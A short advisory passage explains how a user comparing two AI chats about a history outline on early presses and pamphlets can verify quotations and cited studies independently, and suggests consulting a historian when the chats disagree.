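The user needs to check the sources outside the chats, because a model can invent a quotation and the user has no software that marks which quotations are genuine. If the critic cites Rubin's study of early presses, the user can look it up and see that the outline doesn't mention it. If the two chats end up disagreeing about whether lords mattered more than pamphlets, another round probably won't give the user a new way to decide, only more to read. The user could take that question to a historian, who can answer it in much less time than reviewing the whole outline would take.
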